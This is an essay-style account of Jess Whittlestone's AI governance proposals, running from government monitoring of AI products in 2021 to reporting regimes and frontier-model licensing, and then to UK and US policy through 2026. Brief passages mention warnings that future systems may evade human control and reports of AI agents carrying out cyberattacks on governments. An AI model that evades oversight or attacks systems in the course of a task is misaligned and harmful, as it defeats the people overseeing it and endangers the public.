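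Baum looked for work that both sides would support, whereas Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted the two sides to understand their differences better. Neither approach settles whether a funder with one grant should spend it on biased sentencing software or on superintelligence. Two researchers could describe their positions precisely on all four dimensions and still compete for the same money. Crawford's complaint had been partly about funding, since she noted that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars. Baum accepted that people would always disagree about which effects of AI to focus on, and considered this normal politics.

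A better vocabulary can still help a funder notice work that neither camp is doing, which was how Prunkl and Whittlestone justified their own research. It is less useful when both camps have good projects and the funder can't afford them all.

### What "near-term" means now

People still use the labels, but "near-term" no longer reliably means modest technology or small harms. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a “century in a decade”* (Wiblin, 2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wanted people to take seriously the idea of human-level AI "in the near term". He meant perhaps within five years, well inside the 25 years that Etzioni had thought worth considering.

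MacAskill was also looking for neglected problems that might matter as much as an AI takeover. Whittlestone had wanted a similarly broad view in 2021, though she was thinking mostly about less capable systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* classes AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term existential risks, and nanoweapons as a long-term one. Both labels cover extreme dangers and differ in when those dangers might arise.

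A researcher's field also does not reliably predict which dangers they will write about. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on present-day harms, discussed long-term risks in 2025, and Mittelstadt and Wachter discussed existential risks in 2026.

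## From monitoring AI products to licensing frontier developers, 2021 to 2026

In 2019, Whittlestone and her co-authors called for regulation without proposing a particular law. Over the next four years, her proposals became more specific and more demanding of companies. In August 2021, she wanted governments to study AI products that anyone could buy. By the summer of 2023, she thought some developers would probably need a government licence to train or release certain models.

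The later proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, whose abilities could endanger public safety. They use compute, the amount of computation involved in training or running a model, as a rough guide to which models qualify.

| Date | Who would act | What they would do | Compulsory for companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Governments | Test products on the market and track published research | No |
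| June 2023 | Leading AI companies | Tell the UK government about a new model's compute and abilities, starting before training | No |
| Summer 2023 | Companies training models above a compute threshold | Report to the government and accept audits | Yes |
| Summer 2023, as her personal view | Frontier AI developers | Obtain some form of licence | Yes |

### Measuring what anyone can buy

Whittlestone wrote the first proposal while at Cambridge, with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they argued that AI kept catching governments off guard because governments had too little information about it. Their examples included facial recognition, deepfakes, and recommendation systems that radicalise people. Researchers had been working on these technologies for more than a decade, so officials could have anticipated them. Whittlestone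 and Clark thought governments should track AI as systematically as they already tracked inflation and traffic.

One model for this was Gender Shades, a 2018 project that tested commercial facial analysis systems and found they performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. The following year NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously, since companies keep updating their products. Governments could also publish rankings so companies would compete to have the fairest system.

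The other half of the plan was to track AI research. Officials would count papers, follow scores on standard tests and estimate from publications how much compute each advance had needed. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested monitoring who was using large amounts of compute, as an early warning of who might be building very capable systems. Compute became much more important in her 2023 proposals.

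In a footnote, they wrote that governments "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. Elsewhere in the paper, they allowed one partial exception for security, where companies might privately share confidential information about emerging threats.

This limit made the plan easier to adopt, because a government could start without a new law or any company's agreement. It also suited AI companies. One of the two authors worked for one, but nothing in the paper shows that this was the reason for the limit. But a government that tests only released products may not discover a dangerous ability until the public can already use it.

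Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the objectives for this work and keep the main datasets and tools, partly so that companies would not assess their own work. They also worried that a new measurement body might never connect with the officials who make decisions, so they recommended starting with small pilot projects that met a clear need.

### Asking companies for information before release

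By 2023 companies were publishing less about their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, it declined to share the model's compute and design details, citing competition and safety. The 2021 plan had relied on estimating compute from published papers, which does not work if companies leave out those details.

That June, Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone set out a different approach in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. They argued that AI was improving faster than the government could make policy, and that officials could not see advances coming. Three leading AI companies had promised the government "early access" to their models that week, but nobody had yet worked out what this would involve.

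After interviewing policy researchers, civil servants and staff at leading companies, they proposed a voluntary pilot for a small number of new foundation models, general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks. A company would give the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" before training a model, then send fuller versions during training, before release and after it. Ideally the government would receive reports at least a month before training and at least a month before release.

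The report would cover capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack or designing a weapon. The company would list every evaluation it had run, with the results, who was involved and what safeguards were in place. It would also report how much compute it used, how long training took, which chips it used and where they were. Officials could use the compute figures to forecast how capable later models might be and how quickly they needed to act.

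Mulani and Whittlestone did not think early access could replace these reports. The government lacked the expertise to run some of the evaluations itself, and using a model does not reveal everything about it. A report could also arrive before the model was finished.

Whittlestone had disclaimed privileged access in the 2021 footnote, but less than two years later she recommended a system that depended on it. Her focus had also narrowed from AI products across society to a few of the most powerful models.

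But she and Mulani proposed keeping the system voluntary. They worried that compulsory reporting might reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared, and might discourage them from running evaluations that could reveal risks. To reassure companies, the government could promise to limit how it used the information, perhaps including some protection from liability. Only a few trusted officials would see the full reports, because a leak could help competitors or criminals.

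### The case for a licence

Whittlestone went further that summer, when she co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" with people from universities, think tanks and industry. She explained its main message and gave her own recommendations in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*.

She thought self-regulation would become less adequate as models improved. Experts were warning that near-future systems might help design new weapons, carry out unprecedented cyberattacks and increasingly evade human control. Given these risks, she thought governments could not rely on voluntary compliance, because companies had too many competing incentives.

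Her first recommendation was that the UK work towards mandatory reporting, which is common in industries such as finance, for companies that train models above a compute threshold. She also recommended that the government be able to audit AI companies, directly or through third parties. Weeks earlier, she and Mulani had warned that mandatory reporting might make companies less forthcoming. She did not address that problem in the post, although audits would help, since an auditor can look for what a company has left out.

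She also wanted the government to bring together a wide range of experts to develop evaluations and best practices, and then to enforce them. Licensing was one way to enforce them. If a company has to apply before it trains a model, the government can intervene before the company releases a dangerous one. Her "personal view" was that "some form of licensing for frontier AI development will likely be needed".

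Whittlestone herself raised two objections to licensing. It could keep out new competitors and entrench the leading companies. It also risked regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules end up serving the industry. AI companies had useful expertise but a clear conflict of interest in setting the terms of their own regulation.

To limit the first danger, she suggested competition rules against abuses of dominance and support for wide access to low-risk, beneficial AI systems. She also wanted developers to be liable for some harms even if they had met every condition of their licence, so that licensing did not become a "tick box" exercise. To guard against capture, she wanted institutions that could resist private interests, and she wanted the government to get detailed advice from academics and civil society before adopting anything like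 licensing.

These remedies would work better for ordinary harms than for extreme ones. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid damage it could afford to pay for, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Competition rules can restrain a dominant company, but they do little for a rival that never got a licence. A licensing authority needs a standard for judging applications, and Whittlestone acknowledged that there was no established way to evaluate the risks of frontier models. She was more tentative about licensing than about mandatory reporting. She called enforcement perhaps the most important part of the problem and also the hardest.

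In August she and four others published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a briefing paper for CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. The paper recommended only that the UK "explore" licensing, along with registration and liability. It was firmer about critical infrastructure, recommending that the government set "red lines" against using autonomous AI agents to control things like the power supply or the nuclear deterrent.

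Whittlestone had added stronger controls on the most powerful models while keeping much of the 2021 plan for broader monitoring. Janjeva and colleagues wanted the government to collect reports of AI incidents, measure how many jobs AI was displacing and analyse research publications to follow progress around the world. They also wanted policymakers to learn from people AI had already harmed, such as school students whose exams an algorithm had marked unfairly.

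### Doubts about the companies and the focus on extreme risks

When TIME profiled her in September 2023, Whittlestone was "somewhat skeptical" of AI companies' claims that big benefits for society were close if governments let them push ahead. She was also aware that many people working on AI safety and governance had jobs in the industry, and she hoped to take extreme risks seriously without that conflict of interest.

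In July the White House had secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. Whittlestone thought they were a good start, but she wanted the UK's AI summit that autumn to move towards real accountability, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies".

She had mostly focused on extreme risks, but now that they were getting much more attention, she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She thought inequality, disinformation, damage to democracy and concentrated power were getting too little attention in UK policy, and she had encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts around the summit.

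The word "almost" matters because she was not dismissing extreme risks. Her concern about power also fits the previous month's briefing paper, in which Janjeva and colleagues described the same self-reinforcing growth of leading companies that she and Clarke had set out in 2022. Janjeva and colleagues suggested that the resulting imbalance of power made it easier for governments to welcome voluntary commitments.

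Whittlestone told TIME that there were sometimes trade-offs between reducing present and future harms, but that many solutions, such as more scrutiny of technology companies, would help with both. Licensing is a difficult case because it might make a catastrophe less likely but also give a few companies more power.

### Is government access still voluntary?

In November 2023 the UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before companies release them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and the government would need legislation to give it that power.

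In September 2026 AISI lost access to new models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House had asked companies to withhold them from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. Mulani and Whittlestone had worried about whether companies would cooperate, but this interruption came from a foreign government's request. A UK law might not have solved the problem, since the UK and US governments could have made opposite demands of American companies.

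The UK's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Even so, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office only asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that the government would pursue the agreement through its 2027 G20 presidency before introducing a dedicated AI law.

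CLTR had criticised the reliance on voluntary arrangements in a September 2025 report on AI emergencies. It described the existing safeguards as "imperfect and fragile", as quoted in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. CLTR wanted an AI bill that would make companies report serious incidents and let the government, in a crisis, demand information, direct companies' actions and restrict access to a model. Whittlestone's 2023 recommendations had mostly been about preventing a dangerous release, while these powers would also apply after something had gone wrong. These proposals are CLTR's position and not necessarily hers in every detail.

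Parliament and ministers were discussing similar ideas a year later. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers such as an AI "kill switch" in September 2026. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

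Narayan was reluctant to introduce a separate AI law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes him as refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Within days of that article, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

The government then turned to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that a new government clause would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their models and impose sanctions. For example, the developer of a model used by an energy company might count as a critical supplier.

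If Smith is right, the bill could give the government compulsory access to some frontier models. But the Prime Minister's Office describes it more modestly, as tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, with a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Parliament had not passed it by the end of November.

None of this shows that Whittlestone caused the UK's policies. Mulani and Whittlestone noted that a government white paper had already raised the idea of compulsory reporting for models above a certain size.

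The United States has gone further in practice. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as effectively a licensing system. Whittlestone had a different system in mind, in which companies would apply before training, and she wanted wide consultation first.

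### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not adopt their plan. These are hard to test because the UK adopted something similar to part of the plan. AISI gives the government its own technical expertise but focuses on frontier models, while the 2021 plan covered AI products throughout the economy.

They predicted that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release AI that harmed others, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. There has been harm. Breese describes reports that AI agents from American companies carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. CLTR also concluded in 2025 that the UK lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis. It is less clear that companies were exploiting a lack of monitoring, since Breese describes the agents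 as behaving unpredictably. Governments have also acted on some harms. For example, the UK has banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

The second prediction was that companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, and that surprising releases would lead to hurried, badly informed laws. The first part held up well. OpenAI, for example, withheld details about GPT-4. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities and incidents. It warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

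The prediction of hurried laws has held up less well, at least in the UK, which still has no dedicated AI law. Smith's complaint that the government added its cyber bill clause late, with little time for debate, fits the prediction better. Mulani and Whittlestone's description of policymaking after the launch of ChatGPT as "hasty and panicked" also supports it, but Whittlestone had helped make the prediction.

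Finally, Whittlestone and Clark expected others to fill the information gap, most likely company-funded bodies that would measure AI in ways that suited the companies' commercial interests. Leading AI companies set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, but that alone does not show that it measures AI in a self-serving way. AISI also filled some of the gap, which does not count against the prediction because it assumed that governments would not act. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. Private companies may still do most of the testing, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a projection that the global market for checking AI systems could reach $276 billion by 2030.
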